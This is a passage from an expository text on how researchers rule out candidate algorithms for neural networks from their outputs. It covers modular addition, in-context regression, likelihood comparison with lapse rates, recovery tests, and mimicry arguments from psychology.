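Zhong and colleagues used a second measure, gradient symmetry, to rule out the Clock. It compares how a logit responds to small changes in the internal representations of a and of b. The two responses should match under the Pizza formula but generally not under the Clock formula. The average similarity was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network. Gradient symmetry is not an output test, because an experimenter can only enter whole numbers and must make the small changes inside the network. Swapping a and b in the input would not distinguish the formulas,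 since both give the same logits in either order.

Many networks fitted neither candidate. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy represented the numbers as circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. Sorting every network into Clock or Pizza by distance irrelevance alone would have mislabelled these networks.

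### One algorithm or two?

Two replies in 2025 argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

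The theorem cannot split 59 in this way because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each unit responds to a wave of a certain frequency and is active for numbers near the wave's peaks. One frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the correct one. The number of frequencies should grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in their experiments. When they replaced units with fitted waves, many networks of different architectures and depths kept their accuracy.

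On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are like two programs for breadth-first search that store their lists differently. But the comparison depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify. The Clock and the Pizza give different logits, so they are different candidate algorithms in the sense used here. The approximate remainder account does not specify the logits, so distance irrelevance cannot be evidence against it. It describes a family of candidates, and evidence that networks belong to the family does not show that its members are the same. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which concerns what function is computed. But their account goes beyond the function, because it also predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus and that units respond to approximate groups.

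*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) raises the more damaging objection that the supposed Clock networks may not run the Clock. Two angles define a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and their sum defines a point on a circle. The paper argues that all the networks approximate the same map from the torus to the circle. This map is the Clock's angle addition, so the disagreement is about the intermediate steps.

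They examined Zhong and colleagues' published models and hundreds of newly trained ones. In the first layer after attention, the Clock network's activations formed almost the same flat disc as the Pizza network's, which is what averaging two points produces. The strength of these activations also depended on a − b. Some units in networks with ordinary attention combined this pattern with the kind of term expected from the Clock, so a mixture of the two is possible.

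Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated distance irrelevance for many networks. The scores of transformers with fixed and ordinary attention overlapped substantially, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant. On their measure of the gap between two distributions, these groups were 0.21 apart, while fixed-attention transformers were 1.24 away from a simpler type of network without attention that receives the two numbers side by side. This third type had high distance irrelevance and formed a torus in its first layer.

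The signature therefore separates networks, but the difference it detects may be between a disc and a torus, or between degrees of mixture, rather than between the two algorithms as first described. A low score is still evidence against the exact Clock, and a high score is evidence against the exact Pizza. Neither score shows that the remaining candidate is correct, and some networks now called "Clock" may be using a different algorithm.

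### Regression from examples in the prompt

Some networks output a number instead of choosing from a list, so researchers can measure how far each prediction is from what each candidate algorithm predicts. In linear regression, for example, each input x is a list of numbers, and the answer y is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its own hidden weight. The network receives some examples of x and y, then predicts y for a new x. This is called in-context learning because the network learns from the examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed.

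Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on this task and compared their predictions with those of several standard methods:

- **Least squares** chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If several sets of weights tie, it chooses the smallest ones, measured by the sum of their squares.
- **Ridge regression** adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them towards zero.
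- **One step of gradient descent** starts from zero weights and moves them once in the direction that most quickly reduces the error.
- **Nearest neighbours** averages the answers of the most similar examples.

The methods differ most when there are fewer examples than weights. Suppose x has two numbers and the only example is x = (2, 1) with y = 5. The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit perfectly. For the new input (1, 0), the methods predict:

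| Method | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1.67, 0.83) | 1.67 |
| One gradient step, step size 0.05 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Nearest neighbour | none | 5 |

A second example, x = (1, −1) with y = 1, would leave (2, 1) as the only weights that fit. Every method that fits the examples exactly would then make the same predictions, so distinguishing these methods requires problems with too few examples to determine the weights.

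Akyürek and colleagues used two measures of agreement. The squared prediction difference is the average squared gap between two methods' predictions for the same examples and new inputs. The implicit weight difference is the squared distance between the weights behind two methods' predictions. To find a network's implicit weights, the experimenter keeps the examples fixed, collects the network's predictions on many new inputs, and fits a linear formula to those predictions. This measure uses only outputs, and can show which part of the input x a network weights incorrectly.

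In the main experiment, x had eight numbers and the network had 16 layers. For almost any number of examples, the network's predictions differed from those of least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures, after adjusting for the number of weights. The other methods' predictions matched the network's considerably less well. With fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions were also consistent with the smallest weights that fit the examples, as are those of least squares. These results rule out nearest neighbours and a single gradient step as explanations of this network's predictions.

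### What changes with noise and depth

If the answers in the examples contain random noise, the predictor with the lowest expected error is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², rather than an exact fit. Here σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the hidden weights. For every combination of σ² and τ² that Akyürek and colleagues tested, ridge regression matched the network most closely at this optimal λ. Least squares is the limiting case as the noise shrinks to zero.

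In an experiment on data without noise, Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm closest to a network's behaviour depended on its number of layers. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. They describe these changes as transitions between algorithms.

The one-layer result needs careful interpretation because even the best match was not close. Gradient descent does have some independent support. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Mahankali and colleagues that a gradient step is an optimal solution for a one-layer network with simplified attention, but adds that deeper networks can behave differently.

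### The same estimate from different procedures

Least squares specifies which weights to choose, but not how to calculate them. One procedure solves the equations for the weights directly, another updates the solution after each example, and gradient descent approaches it through many small steps. When several solutions fit, gradient descent reaches the same smallest solution if it starts from zero weights. In the example with x = (2, 1), increasing the step size from 0.05 to 0.1 gives the least-squares weights (2, 1) after a single step.

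Another reason the match reveals little about the procedure is that training minimizes average squared error, and least squares or ridge regression gives the lowest possible error in this task. Any network that has learned the task very well must therefore make nearly the same predictions, whatever steps it follows. The close match is strong evidence that training succeeded, but deviations from the optimum, such as those of the small networks, reveal more about how a network calculates.

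Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their output tests do not show how the network arrives at its estimate. They proved that transformers can carry out both gradient descent and a direct form of ridge regression, but this does not show that the network uses either one. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, still presents both the gradient-based and the direct accounts.

### How fast the estimate improves

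Procedures that reach the same estimate can approach it at different speeds. Fu and colleagues compared gradient descent with iterative Newton, a method that repeatedly improves an estimate of the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. With a single weight, each Newton step squares the relative error, so an error of 50% becomes 25%, then 6.25%, then 0.39%. A gradient step multiplies the error by a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, an error of 50% becomes 25%, then 12.5%, then 6.25%. Six Newton steps reduce the error as much as 63 of these gradient steps.

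Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 weights. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output stage on that layer's activations. They then found the number of Newton or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the layer's. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton steps. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

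This is strong evidence against the network taking one plain gradient step per layer, but it does not show that the network uses Newton's method. BFGS, another method that uses information about the curvature of the error, also improved at a rate similar to that of the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some method that uses curvature. They also note later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, in which a variant of gradient descent imitates iterative Newton.

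Another reason for caution is that the trained network cannot be using the construction in the paper's proof. That construction needs k + 8 layers for k Newton steps, so 12 layers would allow only four, but the network's final predictions matched about 21 steps.

The comparison between layers depends partly on the network's internals, because the new output stages take its activations as input and may compute part of the answer themselves. In a related experiment that relies less on internals, Fu and colleagues used data that varied much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent but hardly affects Newton's method. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer network still performed well. If the network were using plain gradient descent, it would have to perform about 167 steps in each layer.

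Fu and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input in order and has limited memory. Its average error was similar to that of Newton's method after five steps. When they tested it again on examples it had already seen, it did better on recent ones than on early ones. Online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, does the same, but Newton's method after five steps does not. The average error therefore did not distinguish between these two candidates, but the pattern of errors across examples did.

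### Switching between strategies

A network may also adapt its strategy to the examples it receives. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, tested this on regression problems with two noise levels (standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5). The best ridge regression penalty, λ, is 25 times larger at the higher level. Given 20 examples, a single transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any fixed λ. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

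This rules out one fixed ridge penalty for the whole range of inputs. Bai and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could replace it. The network could calculate several ridge solutions and keep the one that best predicts held-back examples, or examine the data first and then choose a method. They proved that transformers can implement both. But a network could instead average the two ridge predictions, giving more weight to the one that better fits the examples. With enough examples to reveal the noise level, averaging would also come close to the lowest error at both noise levels.

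Comparing individual predictions would be a better test than comparing average errors. When the examples leave the noise level uncertain, a network that selects one of the two ridge solutions should predict values close to that solution's, while a network that averages the two should often predict values in between.

### Language models trained on text

All of these networks learned regression from sequences of regression problems. Language models are trained on text, and in-context learning emerges without training aimed specifically at it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from the specially trained networks are weak evidence about language models, because a transformer that can run gradient descent may not learn to do so from text.

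In their most direct output test, Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples of a news classification task, and the predictions of LLaMa-7B, an open language model, changed. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The result therefore rules out any exact procedure that ignores order, including standard gradient descent and least squares, but not an approximate version whose errors depend on order. Procedures that process examples one at a time can also depend on order, but the language model was considerably more sensitive to it than the two procedures of this kind that they tried.

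Shen and colleagues also trained the model on the same examples by actual gradient descent, then compared its ten most probable tokens with those it produced when the examples were in the prompt. The two lists overlapped less than lists from prompts with the examples in different orders. However, most pairs of models trained with different gradient-descent settings also had little overlap. A small overlap can therefore exclude only the versions of gradient descent they tested, not gradient descent in general. They could not search every part of the model that might act as a smaller model inside it, and they conclude that the question remains open.

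Language models can also do numerical regression, which would allow a closer comparison. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) compares models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 with standard statistical methods such as random forests on linear and non-linear problems. Similar average errors would not show that a model and a method make similar predictions, since one could predict too high where the other predicts too low. An experimenter could instead measure the squared prediction difference on problems with too few examples to determine the weights. The model's implicit weights would then show whether it uses small weights, as minimum-norm least squares does, or some other solution.

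## Deciding when the data rule a candidate out

A mismatch between a candidate's predictions and a network's answers counts against the candidate, but an experimenter has to decide how large a mismatch rules it out. The usual method is to score each candidate by the probability it gave to the network's answers. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain this method for psychologists in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, and it works the same way for networks.

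The likelihood of a candidate is the product of these probabilities over all the items. Because the product quickly becomes tiny, researchers add up the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and a higher value is better. Researchers compare two candidates by the difference between their log-likelihoods, which is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. A single score means little on its own, since 100 tosses of a fair coin score −69.3 even under the correct assumption that the coin is fair.

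A deterministic candidate without a lapse rate assigns a probability of 0 to every answer except its own, so a single slip by the network makes the product of the probabilities 0 and rules the candidate out. The simplest lapse rate, ε, gives the candidate's answer a probability of 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over the other answers. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes this version for human choices.

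Where possible, the score should use the specific wrong answers the network gives. Suppose a network answers 302 instead of 402 to 147 + 255. A rule that guesses the carry into the hundreds gives 302 a probability of 50%. A rule that works out the carry but lapses 2% of the time gives it only 0.002%, if the lapses are spread evenly over the other 899 three-digit numbers. The ratio of these probabilities is about 22,000, compared with 25 if the answer is counted only as wrong. The larger ratio overstates the evidence for the guessing rule, because real lapses tend to produce numbers similar to the correct answer.

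### A worked example

Suppose a network answers 100 sums in which a carry passes through a column that sums to 9, and gets 60 right. Rule A guesses the carry, as the one-digit lookahead rule does, and predicts 50% accuracy. Rule B works out the full carry and has a lapse rate of 2%, so it predicts 98%. To keep the arithmetic short, the scores count each answer only as right or wrong:

- A: 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3
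- B: 60 × ln 0.98 + 40 × ln 0.02 = −1.2 − 156.5 = −157.7

The results are about 10³⁸ times more probable under A than under B, so B is out.

A third candidate is a mixture that uses B on a fifth of the sums and A on the rest. It predicts 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 50% = 59.6% accuracy, and its log-likelihood is 60 × ln 0.596 + 40 × ln 0.404 = −67.3. This is 2.0 higher than A's, so the results are only about 7 times more probable under the mixture than under A.

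Even that overstates the evidence for the mixture, because the share of one fifth was chosen to fit the results. Researchers often correct for adjustable parameters with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus ln n for each fitted parameter, where n is the number of items. Lower values are better. The BIC is 138.6 for A, which has no fitted parameters, and 139.2 for the mixture, which has one, so A is now slightly ahead.

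A Bayes factor instead corrects for the parameter by averaging the likelihood over all its possible values. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor favours the mixture over A by 1.9 to 1. The two corrections put different candidates ahead, which is good evidence that the data cannot distinguish between them.

In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2009) compared three formulas for how people forget word lists. They judged Bayes factors of 3.3 and 5.6 too weak to rule out any formula, called 10.4 and 30.6 strong evidence, and called 336 and 992 decisive.

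So the results rule out a network that uses B on every sum, but not one that works out the full carry on some sums and guesses on others. A paper that concluded from this that the network "cannot compute carries" would be claiming too much. The results do not quite exclude pure guessing either, since a network that guesses gets 60 or more right about 3% of the time.

### Setting the lapse rate

B scores worse than the mixture because its lapse rate is fixed at 2%. If the experimenter fits the lapse rate to the same 100 answers, the best fit is 40%, and B scores −67.3, as good as the mixture. With only two outcomes, a free lapse rate can keep any candidate that is right more often than chance from being ruled out, and a rate of 50% makes every candidate equivalent to guessing.

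Some researchers who classify people's decision strategies do fit the error rate, but limit it. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* accepts a strategy only if its fitted error rate is below 40%, and otherwise classifies the person as guessing. This limit is lenient enough that a network with 61 correct sums instead of 60 would have passed as a user of B. *Children's Neglect of Probabilities in Decision Making with and without Feedback* is stricter in one respect, because it also requires a strategy to predict at least 66% of a child's choices. Its rules placed 35 of 56 preschoolers in the random category.

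Estimating the lapse rate from separate items is safer. *Psychophysical measurements in children* warns that nobody can identify individual lapses from the answers alone, and describes catch trials, items so easy that nearly every error on them should be a lapse. For addition, these could be sums without carries. If the network gets 4 of 200 such sums wrong, the estimated lapse rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. Even at 5%, B scores −122.9, far below A. B would need a lapse rate of about 30% to match A's score, so its exclusion does not depend on the exact rate.

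However, errors on easy items are not always lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that low sensitivity to a stimulus can also cause such errors, which would make the estimated lapse rate too high. A network may also lapse more often on hard items, which would make the estimate too low. Reporting the lapse rate at which the conclusion would change, here 30%, lets readers judge both risks.

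### Winning the comparison and still being wrong

A likelihood ratio compares candidates only with each other, so one of them always scores best, even if all of them are wrong. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, therefore recommend also running each candidate with its best-fitting parameters to check whether it produces the behaviour in question. A candidate that cannot produce the behaviour is ruled out, even if it had the highest likelihood.

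Palminteri and colleagues show why this is needed with simulated choices between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 15 trials the symbols swap roles, and the simulated learner gradually changes its preference. One candidate repeats its previous choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. Another stays with a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. The repetition rule has the higher likelihood because the learner usually repeats its choices, but when the rule runs by itself, it never tracks the swap. They compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is often right but doesn't explain the weather.

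The repetition rule scored well because it received the learner's real previous choice on every trial. The same can happen with written reasoning. If an experimenter gives a candidate the network's earlier steps and scores its prediction of the next one, a candidate that mostly copies the last line may score well. Having the candidate write the whole solution by itself would expose this.

Few researchers run such a test. Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 studies from leading journals and found that up to 82% of those that used computational models reported no simulations.

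### Recovery tests

Before relying on a comparison, an experimenter should check whether it can identify the right candidate when that candidate is already known. In a recovery test, the experimenter generates artificial answers from each candidate in turn, runs the planned analysis on them, and tabulates how often each candidate wins.

For the 100 sums, the percentages in the table come directly from the binomial formula. The analysis fits the mixture's share each time and picks the candidate with the lowest BIC.

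| True source | A wins | B wins | Mixture wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Mixture (B on a fifth of sums) | 57 | 0 | 43 |

The analysis almost never classifies A as B or B as A, but it classifies this mixture as A more than half the time. If the three sources are equally likely beforehand, 37% of the results classified as A come from the mixture. With 400 sums, the analysis would identify the mixture 92% of the time. The figures in the table also depend on the parameters. For example, a mixture that used B on half the sums would nearly always be identified with only 100 sums.

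Wilson and Collins found a similar imbalance among five models of how people choose between two slot machines, using 1,000 simulated choices at a time. They always identified random choice correctly when it had generated the data, but they identified the most complex model only 30% of the time. When they selected the most complex model, however, they were right 97% of the time, compared with only 54% when they selected random choice, because noisy versions of the other models often looked random. The models were much easier to tell apart when the simulated choices contained less noise.

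A recovery test is a best case, because the true source is always one of the candidates. It also cannot make candidates easier to tell apart when they predict nearly the same answers. For a given number of items, the distance between the candidates' predictions sets a mathematical limit on how well any analysis can distinguish them.

### Averages that hide a switch

The mixture and a uniform 60% chance of success on every sum give the same total, so the total cannot distinguish them. Animal researchers have the same problem with group averages. Ravignani, Westphal-Fitch and colleagues (2015), in *More than one way to see it*, trained ten keas (a kind of parrot) and ten pigeons to pick out rows of tiles that followed a pattern, such as several A tiles followed by equally many B tiles. A bird could do well by checking only whether the row began with two As, or whether it ended with two Bs.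 If half the birds used each shortcut, the group average could suggest that the birds had mastered the pattern when none had.

Every candidate rule was scored separately for each bird. All the birds performed above chance, but none convincingly mastered the pattern. Parrots relied on a few rules, while pigeons used a more varied mix.

With a network, the experimenter can instead split the items by number size, number of carries, or another property that might trigger a switch. Repeating items helps when no such property is known. Suppose the network answers each of the 100 sums ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. About one sum should get nine or more correct answers if the network always guesses afresh, compared with about 20 if it reliably uses B on 20 particular sums. The test fails if the network's "guess" depends on some irrelevant feature of the sum, because it would repeat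 the same guess each time. Reversing the order of the two numbers or rewording the question would help reveal this.

Strategies can also change over time. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that a model with a single strategy correctly predicted 70% of one mouse's choices on trials kept out of the fitting, while a model that switched between four states predicted 78%. Testing on those trials guards against favouring the second model merely because it is more flexible. A network can react to earlier sums only if it receives them in the same conversation rather than in separate prompts.

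Switching between strategies also affects the lapse rate. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that pooling choices made from different starting biases can produce errors that look like random lapses but depend on the preceding trials. An unusually high lapse rate is therefore a reason to look for a second strategy.

### Counting independent answers

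The likelihood calculation multiplies the probabilities as if each answer were a separate piece of evidence. If the 100 sums were ten groups of ten near-copies, and the network always got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the experimenter would have only ten pieces of evidence. The likelihood ratio favouring A over B would shrink from about 10³⁸ to about 6,900, which still excludes B, and the ratio favouring the mixture over A would shrink from 7 to 1.2.

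Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how correlation between questions affects the standard error on real benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. When Miller allowed for the correlation between questions about the same passage, the standard error of the score tripled, equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions.

Several answers to one question are also correlated, so ten answers to each of 100 sums do not count as 1,000 independent answers. Averaging them still reduces the noise from sampling. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the network answers without written reasoning, using the probability it gives to the correct answer achieves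 the full reduction without repeated sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements such corrections, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Signatures found after the fact

An experimenter who looks through enough patterns will find one that a candidate fails to predict. If a true candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Lee and colleagues (2019) list HARKing, the selective use of hypotheses after seeing the results, among psychology's questionable research practices. One remedy is the registered report, in which researchers submit their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. More than 100 psychology journals had adopted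 the format by 2019.

Exploring the data is still a good way to find signatures. Levy and Geva's finding that errors cluster at multiples of ten would be just as informative if they had noticed it by accident, as long as it held for new sums. Researchers who study networks can usually generate new items in minutes, so they have little reason to test a signature on the data that suggested it.

### More than one training run

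Training runs can differ as widely as the hundred BERT runs did, so the experimenter should score each one separately. Pooling runs, like pooling birds, can produce an average that describes none of them. People differ too, and when Cavagnaro and colleagues repeated their memory experiment four times with different participants, two repetitions favoured one formula and two were inconclusive.

If the data rule out candidate B in all of ten training runs, up to about 26% of further runs could still produce a network that uses it, at 95% confidence. Reducing that figure to 5% takes 59 runs without an exception. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model that many times, and many commercial models exist in only one version. Further runs are necessary only if the claim is about what training on a task produces, rather than about one particular model.

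### Choosing the next item

So far, the experimenter has fixed all the items in advance. Adaptive testing instead uses each answer to choose the next item:

1. Give each candidate a starting probability.
2. For every available item, work out how much the answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is correct.
3. Give the network the item with the largest expected reduction.
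4. Update the candidates' probabilities with Bayes' rule, update their parameters too if they have any, and return to step 2.

The expected reduction in uncertainty about which candidate M is correct, given the answer Y, is their mutual information, H(M) − H(M | Y). H(M) is the uncertainty before the answer, and H(M | Y) is the average uncertainty after it. With two equally likely candidates, an answer that identified the correct one would reduce the uncertainty by 1 bit.

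The one-digit lookahead rule predicts 50% accuracy on the leading digit of both 250 + 140 and 254 + 145, while the noisy estimate predicts 98% and 58%. Testing the network on 250 + 140 gives an average of 0.256 bits of information about which candidate is right, about 55 times the 0.005 bits from 254 + 145. If the network gets the leading digit of 250 + 140 wrong, the probability of the lookahead rule rises from 50% to 96%. If it gets the digit right, the probability falls to 34%.

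Cavagnaro and colleagues used this method to choose how long people had to remember a list of words. In one repetition, it first selected delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where one formula predicted much steeper forgetting than the other two. After the first participant's answers, it selected 1, 11 and 36 seconds for the next participant. People seem to be poor at making these choices unaided. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a study in which an economics game that experts designed to separate several hypotheses was more expensive and less informative than a computed design.

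The method only tests for disagreements among the listed candidates. If none of them is correct, the whole experiment may only separate two wrong ones, so it should always include some randomly chosen items. The method is also less useful for networks than for people, because thousands of short answers from a network cost very little. It is more useful when each answer requires long written reasoning or when a company charges for access.

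### Checking a published claim

A reader can check a claim that some algorithm has been ruled out by asking:

1. Does the candidate assign a probability to every answer, including the wrong ones?
2. Did the lapse rate come from separate items, and how high would it have to be for the candidate to survive?
3. Do the rivals include guessing, a bias towards common outputs, and a mixture that uses the candidate on only some items?
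4. Does the candidate fail to produce the observed pattern when it runs by itself, or did it only score worse than a rival?
5. Did a recovery test with the same number of items identify the true source reliably?
6. How many independent items are there, once near-copies and repeated answers are grouped together?
7. Did the researchers choose the signature before seeing the data, or confirm it on new items?
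8. Do the results hold within each type of item, or only on average?
9. How many training runs and prompts did the researchers test, and does the claim extend beyond them?
10. Could the way the network reads the input, or the way a program extracts its answers, account for the errors?

If every answer is published along with the items, readers can work out most of 1 to 6 and 8 themselves. They would need new data to check a signature chosen after the results were known, or a claim about training that rests on one run.

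## What tests of outputs can and cannot establish

An experimenter can rule out all but one of the listed algorithms and still be left with the wrong one, because an unlisted algorithm may give the same outputs as the remaining one on every input tested. This is called mimicry. Psychologists and computer scientists have proved that mimicry is possible among some kinds of system and impossible among others, so what an experimenter can establish from outputs depends on which systems they count as possible.

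### A table that can replace any algorithm

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

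Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the capacity to converse sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not the nature of its internal processes. Whoever is right about intelligence, a stored table can reproduce the outputs of any procedure on a finite set of inputs, and this narrower point matters for ruling out algorithms.

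Block's lookup-table argument assumes a limit on the conversation's length. Block answers that programmers could build a table for any given length, though no single table covers every length. The argument also assumes unlimited storage. If a person could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each turn, a table for ten turns would need about 10³⁰ replies, far more separate entries than a network with a trillion weights could store. A network's size can therefore rule out a lookup table even when its outputs cannot, although a more compact algorithm could still produce the same outputs.

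### Representations that compensate for each other

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question. In Anderson's framework, a process E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms the representation, and D turns the result into a response, D(T(E(S))).

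Let f translate every representation of the first kind into one of the second kind. It must never give two representations the same translation, and its inverse, f⁻¹, must be computable. A second model can then use these processes:

- E*(S) = f(E(S))
- T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
- D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D*(T*(E*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus S. The second model therefore gives the same responses as the first, including the same errors.

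In Anderson's example, people see a rotated letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model represents the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and rotates it in small steps until it is upright. A propositional model represents the letter as a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the angles slightly at each step. Both models take longer for letters further from upright.

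The proof shows that nobody can test a representation by itself, because a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation. A candidate algorithm is much easier to rule out because it also specifies the processes. For example, a binary multiplying machine could reproduce the errors of a decimal machine that loses carries, but only with processes arranged to do so. The candidate "multiplies in binary and sometimes loses a carry" still predicts errors that are powers of two, so other errors count against it.

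Matching response times also requires assuming that each step of T* lasts as long as the corresponding step of T, even if it includes two translations. Anderson assumes that the second system can work fast enough, but accepts that knowledge of physiology might rule this out. Researchers usually know much more about a network's hardware and number of layers than psychologists know about the brain, so they have more grounds for rejecting such an assumption.

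Two critics replied. One of them, Zenon Pylyshyn, held that the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same behaviour is "relative complexity evidence", or how a program's work varies with its input, according to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Suppose a decimal procedure takes n steps on a number of n digits, and each translation to or from binary takes n² steps. Going from 10 digits to 100 makes the decimal procedure 10 times longer but a mimic with two translations about 96 times longer, so speeding up the mimic by a constant factor would not make the running times match. However, this kind of evidence excludes only mimics whose extra steps change how their work varies with the input. The propositional model of letter rotation changes its angles without translating anything, and Anderson reports that in actual examples some simpler version of T* had always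 been found.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One objection is to the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, which limits where the theorem applies. If one network keeps every digit of a number and another keeps only a rough magnitude, no such function exists, and the second network cannot reproduce all of the first one's answers. Anderson responded to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

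When the function does exist, the two models' operations correspond step by step, and Anderson endorses the view that the difference between the models is then almost meaningless. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether such models run the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify.

### Serial and parallel processes with the same response times

Experiments on memory provide another case of mimicry. In 1966, Saul Sternberg found that the time people take to search a memorised list rises linearly with the number of items, and he inferred that they check the items one at a time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why that conclusion does not follow.

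The next table gives illustrative average times, in milliseconds, for a search that has to finish every item. The time for each item follows an exponential distribution with an average of 40 milliseconds.

| Items | One at a time | All at once, full speed | All at once, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |
| 8 | 320 | 109 | 320 |

In the last column, the unfinished items share a fixed capacity. With four items left, each proceeds at a quarter of full speed, so one of the four still finishes every 40 milliseconds on average. Under these assumptions, the distribution of search times is the same as for a serial search. Sternberg's straight line therefore ruled out parallel search at full speed, but not parallel search with shared capacity. Townsend adds that inferring parallel search from a flat curve can be much safer than inferring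 serial search from a straight line, because under certain conditions a flat curve is good evidence of parallel processing.

Townsend recommends better experiments rather than concluding that serial and parallel processing are indistinguishable. In one design, the experimenter finds two manipulations that each slow a different part of the task. Suppose each part takes 300 milliseconds, or 400 when slowed. If the parts run one after the other, the total is 600 with neither slowed, 700 with one and 800 with both. If they run at the same time and both have to finish, the totals are 300, 400 and 400. The second manipulation adds its full effect in the serial case and nothing in the parallel case. If the times vary randomly and the two parts are independent, the combined effect in the parallel case should be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The design also requires that neither manipulation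 affects the other part.

This design is hard to transfer to language models. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation in one pass for every input of a given length, so it has no informative response time. The length of written reasoning does vary, but a model writes tokens one after another regardless of how it computes each one. If two manipulations each added 100 tokens to the reasoning and together added 200, this would not show that the computation behind the tokens was serial.

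### Machines with a limited number of states

Finite automata are simple enough for exact results about mimicry. *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) defines a deterministic finite automaton as having finite sets of possible inputs and states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set of accepting states. Its only output is whether its current state is accepting.

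For example, an account might lock after two failed logins in a row. The inputs are a successful login (s) and a failed login (f), and the accepting states are the ones where the account is open.

| State | Output | Next state after s | Next state after f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures (start) | Open | No failures | One failure |
| One failure | Open | No failures | Locked |
| Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |

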